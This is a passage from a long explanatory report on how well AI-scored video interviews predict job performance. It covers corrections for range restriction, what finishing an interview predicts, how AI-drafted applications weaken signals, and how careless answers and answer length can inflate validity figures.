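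The increase from 0.19 to 0.24 comes entirely from the careless attempts, which the employer could remove at no cost by discarding very short answers. The score is no better at telling a good worker from a mediocre one. Quoting 0.24 credits the score with filtering out disengaged applicants. That would be fair if the employer would otherwise have hired at random from everyone who reached the last question, but few employers would do that.

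The larger figure also requires a stronger assumption, that the relationship between score and performance among hires continues down to scores at which the employer hired nobody. A capable applicant who made little effort in the interview may score 30, and data on hires who scored 75 or 85 cannot show how well that person would have done the job.

Correcting a correlation does not make up for a small sample either. With 200 hires, an observed 0.15 is compatible with true values from about 0.01 to 0.28, and at *u* = 1.3 this range becomes roughly 0.01 to 0.36. Corrections also compound. Sackett and colleagues recommend adjusting for noisy ratings first and then for range restriction. If agreement between supervisors' ratings is 0.60, the 0.15 rises to 0.19 after the first step, and to 0.30 after the second at *u* = 1.6. The estimated validity has then doubled without any new data on the hires.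 A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the uncorrected correlation, the size of each correction and the pool each one refers to.

Non-finishers have no score, so no formula can account for them, and the spread of scores in the wider pool has to leave them out. Entering a zero for each of them would make that spread look very wide. Suppose 60% of those invited do not finish, and finishers who made a real attempt average 60 points. With the zeros added, *u* is about 3, and the same correlation of 0.15 among hires becomes 0.41. Almost all of the increase comes from treating a missing interview as a terrible one. To learn how non-finishers would have performed on the job, an employer needs information about them from outside the interview.

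### How large the correction should be

The formula above, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike labelled Case II in 1949, strictly fits an employer that hired on the score alone. Sackett and colleagues call this exceedingly rare. Most employers also use résumés, other interviews and a manager's instinct, and other formulas exist for such cases. How much the spread shrinks depends heavily on whether the employer used the score at all, as Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculated:

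| How the employer chose | Spread of scores among hires, compared with applicants | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Top half on the score itself | 60% | 1.67 |
| Top tenth on the score itself | 41% | 2.44 |
| Top half on something that correlates at 0.5 with the score | 92% | 1.09 |
| Top tenth on something that correlates at 0.5 with the score | 89% | 1.12 |

In the example, the correction would raise the correlation from 0.15 to 0.25 if the employer had hired the half of applicants with the highest scores. If it had hired the top half on another measure that correlates at 0.5 with the score, the correction would raise the correlation only to about 0.16. Different kinds of selection methods seldom correlate above 0.5, so the correlation for a test that played no part in hiring usually needs little correction.

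AI interview scores often do play a part in hiring decisions. If an employer adds together two unrelated measures with equal weight, each correlates at 0.71 with the total, and Sackett and colleagues suggest that range restriction starts to matter at about 0.70. So the correction can be worth making for a tool in live use, if the employer knows the spread of scores among its own applicants. Estimating *u* from the hiring rate is unsafe. Across 174 American colleges, the true *u* for scores on the SAT, an admissions test, averaged 1.2. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants, which would imply 1.54 if they had admitted on SAT scores alone.

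Sackett and colleagues argue that for decades meta-analyses of hiring methods, which pool the results of many studies, overcorrected for applicants who were never hired. Some of the pooled studies are predictive, meaning that researchers test applicants and later compare the scores with the performance of those hired. About 80% are concurrent, meaning that researchers test existing employees and compare the scores with their current performance. Only predictive studies have scores for applicants, so only they can give a value for *u*. Meta-analysts applied the large values from predictive studies to every study, including the concurrent ones, where the employer had almost never used the test to hire anyone.

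In a European meta-analysis of cognitive tests, the researchers had a *u* for only 20 of 120 studies. The average was 1.61, and about half of the values came from hiring rates. They applied that average to all the studies and corrected for noisy ratings, which raised the validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies were concurrent. In a meta-analysis of interviews, the researchers had no applicant data for the concurrent studies, so they assumed that those employers had hired the top 5%.

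Sackett and colleagues recalculated the averages for overall job performance, keeping the correction for noisy ratings but mostly dropping the one for range restriction. The older estimates in the table are from Schmidt and Hunter, whose 1998 summary became the standard reference.

| Method | Average before corrections | Older estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for all, scored to a guide) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
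| Cognitive test | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews rank first among the methods reviewed in the revised figures. However, their validity would fall between about 0.18 and 0.66 in 80% of settings, so one employer's result may be far from the average. These figures come from interviews that people conducted and marked, so they may not apply to software. Liff and colleagues report an uncorrected validity of 0.24 for HireVue's interview scores across five organisations. The comparable figure for structured interviews is the uncorrected 0.32, not the corrected 0.42.

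For cognitive tests, even 0.31 may be too high. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the corrected validity at 0.22, using only data from this century. Vendors who cite the old 0.51 to justify games that imitate cognitive tests are using a figure more than twice the newest estimate.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected and described conditions in which hiring would have narrowed the range of employees' scores considerably. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that they do favour correcting when information about the applicant pool is available. They accept that these conditions can occur but think they are uncommon. A concurrent study needs a large correction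 only if the employer hired on something that correlates above 0.70 with the new test and took only about the top tenth of applicants.

Other critics add that predictive and concurrent studies have tended to give similar raw correlations, which would be surprising if hiring had narrowed the scores much more in one than in the other. They also object that a deliberately cautious estimate is still biased. The similarity could have other explanations, though, because applicants and existing staff differ in how hard they try and how much reason they have to exaggerate. The old studies rarely recorded how employers had chosen their staff, so they cannot show which explanation is right. The argument over cognitive tests continues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which several of the critics co-wrote.

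Both sides would correct the validity of a score that the employer had used to choose its hires, as long as the correction compares those hires with the right pool. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients for cognitive tests from four periods. They found that earlier researchers had overcorrected by comparing hires with the whole national workforce instead of recent applicants for the same job. Applicants for any one occupation have become more alike, which Steel and Fariborzi attribute to rising education, and in about three quarters of cases the correction is now minimal. Including careless attempts in the pool exaggerates a score's validity in the same way. An employer can avoid most of the problem by hiring some people at random, or by hiding the scores until the performance ratings are in, because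 the scores of its hires will then vary almost as much as those of the applicants who finished the interview.

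## What finishing the interview predicts by itself

Applicants who don't finish the interview have no score, but any employer that sends out invitations can still see who was invited and didn't finish, at no extra cost.

### How a costly step sorts applicants

Avery and colleagues treat an applicant's decision as a comparison. She completes the interview if her chance of getting the job, times the value of the job to her, minus the cost of the interview, is at least as good as her outside options. Let *V* be what the job is worth to her over and above those options, *q* her chance of getting it, and *C* the cost of the interview in time and discomfort. She finishes when *qV* is at least *C*, which is the same as

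$$V \ge \frac{C}{q}.$$

Suppose an applicant would pay $20 to avoid a 40-minute interview and thinks finishing it would give her a 1 in 100 chance of getting the job. Finishing makes sense only if the job is worth at least $2,000 more to her than her alternatives. If she is out of work and would gain $15,000 in the first year, she records her answers. An equally skilled man who likes his present job and would gain only $1,000 closes the page. The employer has separated the two by how much they would gain from the job, without measuring anything about their work.

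Economists call a hurdle like this an ordeal, meaning a burden that produces nothing useful in itself but that only people who want the reward enough will accept, such as a long queue for free food. The AI-led interview at micro1 was a large one. Aka and colleagues calculate that the finishers spent about 4,170 hours on it in total, or 53 hours for every hour that the process saved recruiters.

An ordeal selects people with a high *V*, so it improves hiring only to the extent that those people make better employees. They plausibly stay longer and perhaps work harder, but there is no obvious reason they should be more skilled. An ordeal reveals skill only if skilled people find it easier. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. If able people find studying easier, they are the ones who will think a degree is worth the trouble, and an employer can infer ability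 from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

A programmer with plenty of projects to talk about might put the cost of the effort an interview takes at $10, while one who struggles to think of an example might put it at $40. If each has a 1% chance of getting the job, the interview is worth finishing only if the job is worth at least $1,000 to the first and $4,000 to the second. If it is worth $2,500 to both, only the first will finish. But confident speakers may also find it easier to talk about themselves to a camera, and they are not necessarily the best programmers.

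### When the cost puts off the wrong people

Good applicants may have less spare time and more offers, which can lead them to quit the interview. Suppose a programmer values her evening at $60 and thinks she has a 2% chance of getting the job. The interview is worth her time only if the job is worth at least $3,000 more to her than her next best option. She expects two other offers, so the job is worth only $2,000 more, and she quits. A weaker applicant who values his evening at $20 and has a 1% chance needs a gain of only $2,000. He has no other prospects, so the job is easily worth that much to him, and he finishes while the better applicant is lost. But strong applicants also have a better chance of getting the job, which gives them more reason to finish, so we can't tell from theory alone who will quit. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, these effects seem to have roughly balanced,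 since strong applicants finished about as often as the rest.

A hiring experiment that did not involve AI gives good evidence of this sorting going wrong. *The Selection of Talent* (Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, 2021) describes a trial with an employer in Addis Ababa that was hiring clerks. The researchers randomly assigned job seekers who phoned about the position to one of three offers. According to *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, a third of the 4,689 callers heard that the job paid 1,600 birr a month ($74), a third heard that it paid double, and a third heard that it paid the 1,600 birr wage, plus 100 birr ($4.50) for anyone who came and completed the tests.

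Paying people to apply improved the applicant pool, the opposite of what should have happened if the trouble of applying had been keeping out weak or half-hearted candidates. About 53% of those offered the payment applied, compared with 41% of those offered the ordinary wage, and the applicants had higher average cognitive test scores and grades. The increase in grades was modest, at 0.1 standard deviations, and average work experience and non-cognitive skills did not change. Doubling the wage improved the pool by a similar amount but cost 16 times as much for a single month of employment.

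Abebe and colleagues conclude that the cost of applying was large and higher for abler job seekers. In a post for the World Bank, one of them puts the average cost at up to 13% of a month's wage, including bus fares and lost casual earnings, and estimates that up to 30% of the people not offered the payment could not afford to apply. The researchers' explanation for the higher costs among abler people is that those who can apply cheaply do so often, find work and stop looking, so the able people still looking are disproportionately those for whom applying is expensive. Most of the improvement came from women, the unemployed and people with little experience.

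The result applies only partly to video interviews. Nobody needs a bus fare to record an interview at home, and a programmer in the United States usually has the time. But the explanation about who is still looking does not depend on bus fares, and it could apply to someone who has to find a quiet room and a free evening around two jobs or small children. When Abebe and colleagues asked local managers to predict the test scores of the applicants who had been offered the payment, 66% guessed too low. An employer that calls its non-finishers disengaged may be underestimating them too.

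### The new-job rates at micro1

Aka and colleagues checked whether finishing the interview was associated with getting a new job. Their sample of 2,001 people invited to the AI-led interview included everyone who had passed it and a random selection of the others. In June 2025, five months after these people had applied for the junior programming job, the researchers looked up their LinkedIn profiles and counted anyone who listed a non-freelance job that had started since. The new-job rate is an imperfect outcome because it also depends on how hard people search.

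| Group | People in the experiment | New-job rate |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish | 19,133 | 16.0% |
| Finished and failed | about 6,100 | 21.1% |
| Finished and passed, including the shortlisted | 287 | 23% |
| Passed but not shortlisted (calculated from the other rows) | 252 | about 20.5% |
| Shortlisted by recruiters | 35 | 41% |

People who finished the interview but failed it were still about 5 percentage points more likely to find a job than people who didn't finish. If the random selection had the same mix as the whole pool, it contained about 1,300 non-finishers and 415 people who finished and failed, and the true difference could be between about 1 and 9 points. With only 200 failed finishers, that range would include zero. So finishing probably predicts finding a job, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

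In the July 2025 version of the paper, Aka and colleagues wrote in one passage that the outcomes of non-finishers did not differ statistically from those of finishers, and in others that non-finishers did worse. The revised paper, which gives the 16.0% and 21.1% figures, confirms that non-finishers did worse.

Finishing the interview only weakly predicted having a new job. Choosing at random from finishers instead of from everyone invited would have raised the new-job rate from about 17% to 21%, a completion effect of about 4 points. The validity coefficient, here the correlation between finishing and having a new job, is only about 0.06. Most people in both groups, finishers and non-finishers, had no new job after five months.

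It is also unclear what finishing measures. Aka and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether it reflects motivation to find a job or willingness to put up with the burden of applying. The low rate of new jobs among non-finishers by June counts against the idea that many left because a better offer was on the way. The figures fit better with people being content where they were. The 40 minutes of practice may also have helped some finishers in their next interview, in which case part of the 5 points reflects practice rather than sorting.

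People who passed the interview were about 2 percentage points more likely to list a new job than people who finished it but failed. If six fewer of the 287 people who passed had listed a new job, their rate would have been 20.9%, slightly below that of the people who failed. Allowing for chance in both groups, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 points in favor of those who failed to 8 points in favor of those who passed. The researchers would have needed about 7,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real 2-point gap, but only about 6,400 people finished the interview.

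The 2-point difference disappears if we exclude the 35 people on the shortlist from the 287. About 66 of the 287 had a new job, and about 14 of those were on the shortlist. That leaves about 52 of the other 252, or roughly 20.5%, which is no higher than the rate among people who failed.

This comparison reflects more than the AI's grades. To pass micro1's interview, an applicant needed at least a Mid-level grade in all three technical skills and in soft skills, at least two years of relevant experience, and a score of 70% or more from software that estimated how likely it was that they had not cheated. An applicant with strong grades but only 18 months of experience therefore failed, which would shrink the gap between the two groups if the grades do predict success. Experience may also help people find jobs, which would widen the gap. Comparing new-job rates across the grades would be a cleaner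 test of the grades.

The large jump is the 18 points between passing and reaching the shortlist. The shortlist's 41% is about 14 people out of 35, and the rate for everyone who passed would have given 8. The true rate for people like those on the shortlist could be from about 25% to 57%, but chance alone would seldom produce a gap this wide. Its cause is harder to establish, because the recruiters had the application and the résumé as well as the AI's report, the recording and the transcript. They did not see the résumé score, yet the people they picked had higher résumé scores than those they passed over. They also removed anyone they judged to have cheated. The 41% therefore reflects the report, the résumé and the recruiters' own judgement together.

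In the July 2025 version, recruiters in the experiment's control group, who worked from résumés alone, chose 35 people whose new-job rate was 17 points lower (standard error 8). This suggests that the interview gave recruiters useful information. But the control group had no interview to finish, so its shortlist could include people who would have dropped out, and the completion effect may explain some of the 17 points. The count is also supposed to leave out micro1's own vacancy, which matters with so few people because the jump would vanish if six of the 14 new jobs had been at micro1.

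### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The micro1 applicants applied in January 2025. Any process that sorts applicants by effort sorts them less well when it takes less effort, and applicants now have software that can draft an answer in seconds. Researchers have measured this effect most carefully for written applications.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for one-off jobs with a price and a short written proposal. The sample has about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it addressed the particular job. The paper measures effort as the time between opening the advertisement and applying, which averaged less than a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

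Even this small effort helped predict performance. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals. Among the people hired, each extra point in the proposal's score went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. About 40% of the link between proposals and ratings disappeared once Galdin and Silbert accounted for time spent, so a good proposal predicted good work in large part because it had taken effort. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250.

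In applications from late March 2024 onwards, proposal quality no longer predicted a five-star rating, and its value to employers fell to the equivalent of a $15 price cut. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longest now scored lowest. Time spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers never see that time and could no longer infer it from the text. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. Those employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

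The effect in the real market was milder. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the launch of the AI tool on the same website in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so people who still tailored their own letters got less credit for it. Employers turned to workers' track records instead, and the researchers found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed. However, they followed the market for only five months after the launch, and newcomers have no track record.

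Applicants' use of AI does not have to make applications less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that the effect depends on which applicants AI helps most. Suppose the quality of an answer is the applicant's expertise plus random noise, and the two vary equally. The correlation between quality and expertise is then 0.71. If AI helps weak applicants more and halves the differences due to expertise, the correlation falls to 0.45. If it helps experts more and widens those differences by half, the correlation rises to 0.83. If it helps everyone equally, the correlation stays at 0.71.

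In one set of experiments, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators tried to judge their expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9% on average, because it helped less expert writers slightly more. Among people from non-English-speaking countries, it helped the experts more, and evaluators became more accurate. *Labor market signals* (2026) also reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but this won them no extra interviews because the improvements were in standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

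### AI answers and AI stand-ins in interviews

An interview is harder to delegate to a chatbot than a cover letter, because the applicant has to be there and speak. A chatbot can generate five stories about past projects, but someone reading them off a second screen still spends the fifteen or forty minutes. Some applicants evidently do this, since micro1's recruiters disqualified people they saw using other tabs or devices.

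It is uncertain how common chatbot use is in these interviews. In *Do Cheaters Prosper*, HireVue (2025) inferred that most candidates do not use ChatGPT to cheat in its scored interviews, and that those who use it effectively have to adapt the answers heavily to their own background. If the second point is right, using a chatbot well still takes some effort. But HireVue sells the interviews, and ChatGPT has improved since, as HireVue expected. According to Entrepreneur, HireVue's chief data scientist said in 2024 that there was no reliable way to detect a candidate using generative AI, which makes a low estimate of its use hard to check.

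Scoring software may also fail to mark down untrue answers. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study in which people embellished their qualifications for an AI interviewer. The software scored them as highly as people who described the same qualifications honestly, while human evaluators who watched the recordings generally gave them lower marks. The study involved exaggeration, not chatbot answers, but a story invented by a chatbot would pose the same problem for software that reads only the transcript.

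Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, reports that Ashutosh Garg, chief executive of the hiring-software company Eightfold AI, has launched a service that builds a digital twin of a job seeker from a résumé, work samples and other documents. Garg, who is selling the product, predicts that recruiters will question the twin before they meet the person, and may use software of their own to do it. If he is right, a first interview will take applicants almost no effort, and nearly everyone will finish.

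The completion effect would then shrink towards zero. If only 10% of the people invited at micro1 had dropped out and the gap in new-job rates had stayed at about 5 points, the effect would have been half a point instead of 4. An employer might welcome a rise in its completion rate from 25% to 90%, even though finishing would then predict almost nothing. The same is happening on a smaller scale today, so a completion effect measured in early 2025 may already be too high.

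Making interviews easier to complete would have some benefit. In Addis Ababa, lowering the cost of applying brought in able people whom the cost had kept out, and a chatbot that saves a busy applicant an evening's preparation might do the same. The employer would then have a larger and possibly better pool, but would have to choose from it using only the score or the résumé.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, work out in theory how an employer should screen applicants who can polish what they submit, some much better than others. As those differences grow, the best rule approaches hiring on qualifications and work history alone. The polished material still has some value, and a simple two-track rule captures most of it. The employer advances people with strong records directly, and uses the polished material only to give a second chance to some of those whose records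 would have ruled them out. Applied to interviews, this rule would excuse the strongest applicants from recording one, so the employer would not lose them at that step.

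## How effort affects the scores of those who finish

Some disengaged applicants finish the interview but score low because their answers, perhaps twenty seconds each, contain little to mark. If hired, they might put as little effort into the job, or leave within months for one they wanted more. The score would then predict performance and length of stay even if it could not distinguish skilled applicants from unskilled ones. Ward, Meade and colleagues (2017), in *Careless response and attrition as sources of bias in online survey assessments*, name both careless answering and drop-out as sources of error in online surveys, but a completion rate measures only drop-out.

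### How two groups produce a correlation

Suppose a share *p* of the finishers are disengaged and the rest are engaged, and that the score is unrelated to job performance within each group. Suppose also that the disengaged finishers average *a* within-group standard deviations lower on the score and *b* lower on performance.

Engaged finishers are then *pa* above the overall average score and *pb* above the overall average performance, while disengaged finishers are (1 − *p*)*a* and (1 − *p*)*b* below. The covariance is the average product of each person's two distances from the average:

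$$(1-p)\cdot pa \cdot pb \;+\; p\cdot(1-p)a\cdot(1-p)b \;=\; p(1-p)\,ab$$

The variance of the score is 1 within the groups plus *p*(1 − *p*)*a*² from the gap between them, and the variance of performance follows in the same way. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,ab}{\sqrt{\left(1+p(1-p)\,a^2\right)\left(1+p(1-p)\,b^2\right)}}$$

If *p* = 0.2, *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.8, the average disengaged finisher scores below 93% of engaged finishers and would do the job worse than 79% of them. The correlation is *r* = (0.16 × 1.5 × 0.8) / √(1.36 × 1.102) ≈ 0.16. A vendor could honestly publish this as a validity coefficient, although the score does not predict performance among engaged finishers.

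The result depends heavily on the three assumptions. If only 5% of finishers are disengaged, *r* falls to 0.05, and if 20% are disengaged but the performance gap is 0.4 instead of 0.8, it is 0.08. For *r* to reach 0.24, the uncorrected figure that HireVue's researchers report, 20% of finishers would have to be disengaged and trail the others by about two standard deviations on the score and one on performance. Those gaps are very large, so effort could plausibly explain part of a published validity but probably not all of it.

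The correlation also depends on whose performance the employer sees. If it hires the top-scoring half of finishers, only about 4% of its hires are disengaged, and the correlation among hires drops to about 0.02. The problem is worst when low scorers have outcomes too, as in a pilot where the employer ignores the scores, a trial of the tool on current staff, or a measure that covers everybody, such as the new-job rate. Trials on current staff are especially suspect because employees with nothing to gain have little reason to try, and those who don't bother may be the ones whose managers already rate them poorly.

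### Careless answers in questionnaires

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly in questionnaires, where they call it insufficient effort responding: answering without following the instructions, reading the questions or thinking about them. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015) showed in *Insufficient Effort Responding* that careless answers can strengthen correlations as well as weaken them. Most researchers used to treat such answers as random noise, which weakens correlations.

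Careless answers average near the midpoint of a scale. On a seven-point question about job satisfaction, people who read it mostly answer well above 4, and people who click at random average about 4. If attentive people also average well above the midpoint on a second questionnaire, careless people score lower than they do on both, and the two questionnaires correlate even if their subjects are unrelated. The gaps *a* and *b* grow as attentive people's averages move away from the midpoint. If those averages are at the midpoint, there is no gap, and carelessness only adds noise. Huang, Liu and Bowling found this pattern in a personality questionnaire and in a simulation, and showed with a sample of employees how carelessness can distort the link between two workplace measures.

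Interview questions have no midpoint for careless applicants to choose, and a nearly empty answer should get nearly the lowest mark, so the gap in scores between careless and careful finishers is likely to be large. It is harder to tell whether careless people also do worse at work. *Confounding Effects of Insufficient Effort Responding Across Survey Sources* (Huang, Bowling and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence. In that study, 398 employees described their own personalities, and supervisors rated how well they did their tasks, how much they helped beyond their duties, and how much they behaved in ways that harm the employer. After the researchers controlled for careless answering, the correlations between personality and ratings shrank by an average of 0.08 for tasks, 0.07 for helping and 0.14 for harmful behaviour.

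That could only happen if supervisors also rated the careless employees differently, so *b* was not zero in this group. This is a single sample of employees who filled in questionnaires, so the size of the drop may not carry over to interviews. The same mechanism can affect more than self-descriptions. *Insufficient Effort Responding as a Potential Confound* (2021) used data on 243 people from a training study and found that those who answered surveys carelessly also did worse on objective tests. An employer that finds a correlation between a game score and an interview score may therefore be seeing the effect of effort on both.

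The share of finishers who are careless is uncertain. In *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025) estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses are notably careless, and that many more people are careless for part of a survey. With the same gaps as before, those shares give correlations of 0.05 to 0.13. In the mock-interview study by Hickman and colleagues, 50 of 432 students in one sample and 28 of 317 in another failed at least one question meant to catch people who weren't reading. Yet the students seemed to take the recorded interviews seriously. Many prepared at length or re-recorded their answers, some of them three times or more. People who would skim a questionnaire may still make an effort in an interview, and real applicants have a job at stake. A disengaged share of 20% is therefore probably too high for most interviews that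 lead to real jobs, though it may fit an employer that attracts many speculative one-click applications.

### Longer answers and higher scores

The easiest sign of effort to measure is how much someone says. In the models that Hickman and colleagues trained on observers' ratings, word count raised the predicted score for conscientiousness in all three samples, and for extraversion too. The observers had watched the recordings and may have taken long answers as a sign of diligence. Their conscientiousness ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average with the interviewees' ratings of themselves. A tool's conscientiousness score may partly measure how much the applicant said.

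Commercial software that looks for particular words could favour length in a simpler way, since a longer answer has more chances to include them.

Large language models used as graders also tend to give longer answers higher marks, although perhaps for a good reason. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI graders marked answers against a fixed list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, length and score correlated at between 0.60 and 0.74. But two groups of answers averaging about 230 and 520 characters had almost identical average scores (0.875 and 0.868). The graders gave higher scores to answers that met more of the criteria, and within a question those answers also tended to be longer. AI models wrote all the answers, and they can give short, complete answers, which nervous applicants seldom manage.

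Padding an answer does not seem to help much. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated scoring system and found that repeating the text of people's responses lowered their scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding formulaic phrases raised scores slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations.

Only one test here involved job interviews. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two language models ranked simulated interviews after being told to ignore length. Both still mildly preferred interviews with longer turns, although longer interviews did slightly worse overall. The models were judging the quality of AI-generated dialogues, not scoring applicants.

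So modern scoring software probably rewards content more than word count, which makes padding less of a concern. But producing content also takes effort, so employers still can't tell from a low score whether an applicant had little to say or didn't bother to say it.

Answer length also depends on the interview tool's time limit. Orji (2025), a doctoral thesis on one-way interviews, examines how time limits and preparation time affect interviewees' behaviour and results, and notes that evidence on such design choices is still limited. A two-minute limit cuts off the most talkative applicants, while a five-minute limit lets differences in effort affect length much more. Employers should therefore not pool word counts from interviews with different limits.

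### Four checks, in order

An employer can test how much of the correlation between scores and outcomes comes from effort if it has both for the same people, along with platform logs of the words spoken in each answer, the seconds used on each question, practice time and any retakes. Bowling and colleagues recommend timing each page of a questionnaire separately, because the total can hide that someone rushed most pages and paused for a long time on one. The same reasoning applies to interview questions. Bowling and colleagues also advise using the logarithm of total time, so that a few people who take extremely long don't distort the result.

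A first check is to add answer length and time spent to a regression that predicts performance from the score, and see how much the score's contribution shrinks. In the two-group example, controlling for exactly who was disengaged would reduce the score's correlation with performance from 0.16 to 0. But answer length and time spent are only rough measures of engagement. If word count correlated at 0.7 with being engaged, and was otherwise unrelated to the score and to performance, controlling for it would leave a correlation of about 0.09, so a remaining correlation of that size doesn't prove that the score measures skill. Controlling for several measures of effort together removes more of the influence of engagement than controlling for any one of them.

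The employer should next exclude the applicants who put in the least effort and recompute the correlation between scores and job performance. It should choose the exclusion rule before looking at outcomes, for example by excluding everyone who used less than 30 of the 120 seconds on most questions, then repeat the analysis with a stricter rule and a looser one. It should set aside technical faults first, because a silent recording looks much like a careless one. Hickman and colleagues had to discard 44 of 361 interviews in one sample because the videos were unusable. If the rule catches half of the disengaged finishers, the correlation in the example falls from 0.16 to 0.10.

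Removing low scorers also causes range restriction, which can weaken the correlation even if the score measures skill. The slope, the average gain in performance for each extra point of score, is a better guide because it should stay roughly the same if the score measures skill throughout its range. In the two-group example, the slope falls from 0.14 standard deviations of performance per standard deviation of score to zero once all the disengaged finishers are removed.

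The next step is to check whether the score still separates middling applicants from strong ones. The table divides finishers into fifths by score and shows each fifth's average performance in two invented cases, both with an overall correlation of 0.16 between score and performance. Performance is in standard deviations above or below the average finisher.

| Fifth of finishers by score | Share disengaged, if only effort matters | Performance, if only effort matters | Performance, if the score tracks skill evenly |
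|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 59% | −0.31 | −0.23 |
| Second | 24% | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Middle | 11% | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Fourth | 5% | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Highest | 1% | +0.15 | +0.23 |

If only effort matters, most of the difference lies between the lowest fifth and everyone else, and the highest fifth does only 0.07 better than the middle. If the score tracks skill evenly, the highest fifth does 0.23 better. Employers usually choose among the upper fifths, so this comparison matters most to them, but it is hard to make. An employer would need more than 300 people in each of the two fifths to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.23. Few employers have that many hires in one job, but a vendor with pooled data from many clients might. People can also be partly engaged, so differences in effort could still separate the middle from the top. This check therefore works best after the other two.

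An employer can also test whether the score predicts better than answer length alone, by correlating the number of words each finisher spoke with the same outcome for the same people. Suppose the score has a validity of 0.20 and the word count 0.15, and that the two correlate at 0.6. Together they reach 0.20, so the scoring software adds 0.05 to what the employer could get by counting words. If the word count had the same validity as the score, the employer would be paying for software that predicts no better than a word count. A gap of 0.05 could easily be chance among a few hundred hires, so a small employer should ask the vendor for the comparison. Word count may also quickly lose its value as a baseline, since an applicant reading out an AI-written answer can fill two minutes with little effort.

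### When effort is worth keeping

One could object that these checks remove what the employer is looking for. Conscientious people are organised and dependable, and they tend to do better in a wide range of jobs. Someone who prepares five full answers for a camera may prepare just as carefully for a client. If so, controlling for answer length removes a true signal, and a score that does poorly on these checks may still be a good one. The lower supervisor ratings behind the 2024 result of Huang, Bowling and colleagues support this objection as much as they support the checks, because the ratings describe people's work.

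The student data from Hickman and colleagues may show the same thing. In one sample, the software's extraversion scores correlated with high-school grades at 0.21 to 0.22, but the students' ratings of their own extraversion did not (−0.05). The software's scores rose with word count, loudness, speech rate and variation in smiling. Perhaps the students who made the effort to talk at length in a mock interview had also made an effort with their schoolwork. Fluency or confidence could explain the correlation just as well.

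The right reading depends on why the effort was low. If low effort is a habit, it should continue on the job, and short answers should predict poor ratings months later, even among people who were glad to be hired. The employer then has good reason to keep effort in the score. If the applicant didn't want this job much, short answers should predict declined offers and early resignations, but they should be a weak predictor of performance among those who stay. In that case the gain resembles a completion effect, and asking applicants how interested they are might capture much of it. Low effort could also come from circumstances, such as a noisy flat, a second job or not knowing that short answers lower the score. Effort would then predict nothing, and keeping it in the score would only hurt capable people.

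A retake can help show whether low effort is informative about job performance or hides applicants' skill. The employer could invite everyone who gave short answers to try again, tell them plainly that fuller answers score higher, and keep both scores. If the first score predicts job performance better, the effort people made without prompting was informative. If the second does, low effort had hidden their skill in the first interview.

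Even when effort predicts job performance, it does not justify the price of the scoring, because word count is a rough measure of effort that any recording platform can supply for almost nothing. An employer that only wants to know whether high scorers will do better can count effort in the score's favour, but one deciding whether to buy the software should look at how much the score improves on predictions from word count alone.

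### Applicants who exaggerate

Checks for low effort don't catch applicants who oversell themselves, because an invented story can be as long as a true one and may take longer to prepare.

The University of Georgia finding that AI scores don't penalise exaggeration comes from *From Opacity to Transparency* (Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, 466 people recorded answers for a fictional managerial job. The researchers told one group that a person would assess them, a second that AI would, and a third that AI would and how it would do so. People told only that AI would assess them reported feeling more stressed and making more things up, such as stories about their experience.

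The researchers repeated the test with 398 people applying for a real writing task that paid $50 for two hours. On a seven-point scale of how much they had made up, those facing unexplained AI rated themselves 0.42 points higher than those facing a person. An explanation cut the difference to 0.08, which could be chance. The average rating was only 1.5, so most people admitted to making up very little. Melancon (2026) reports in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* that participants said they had to embellish to do well in a process they could not predict.

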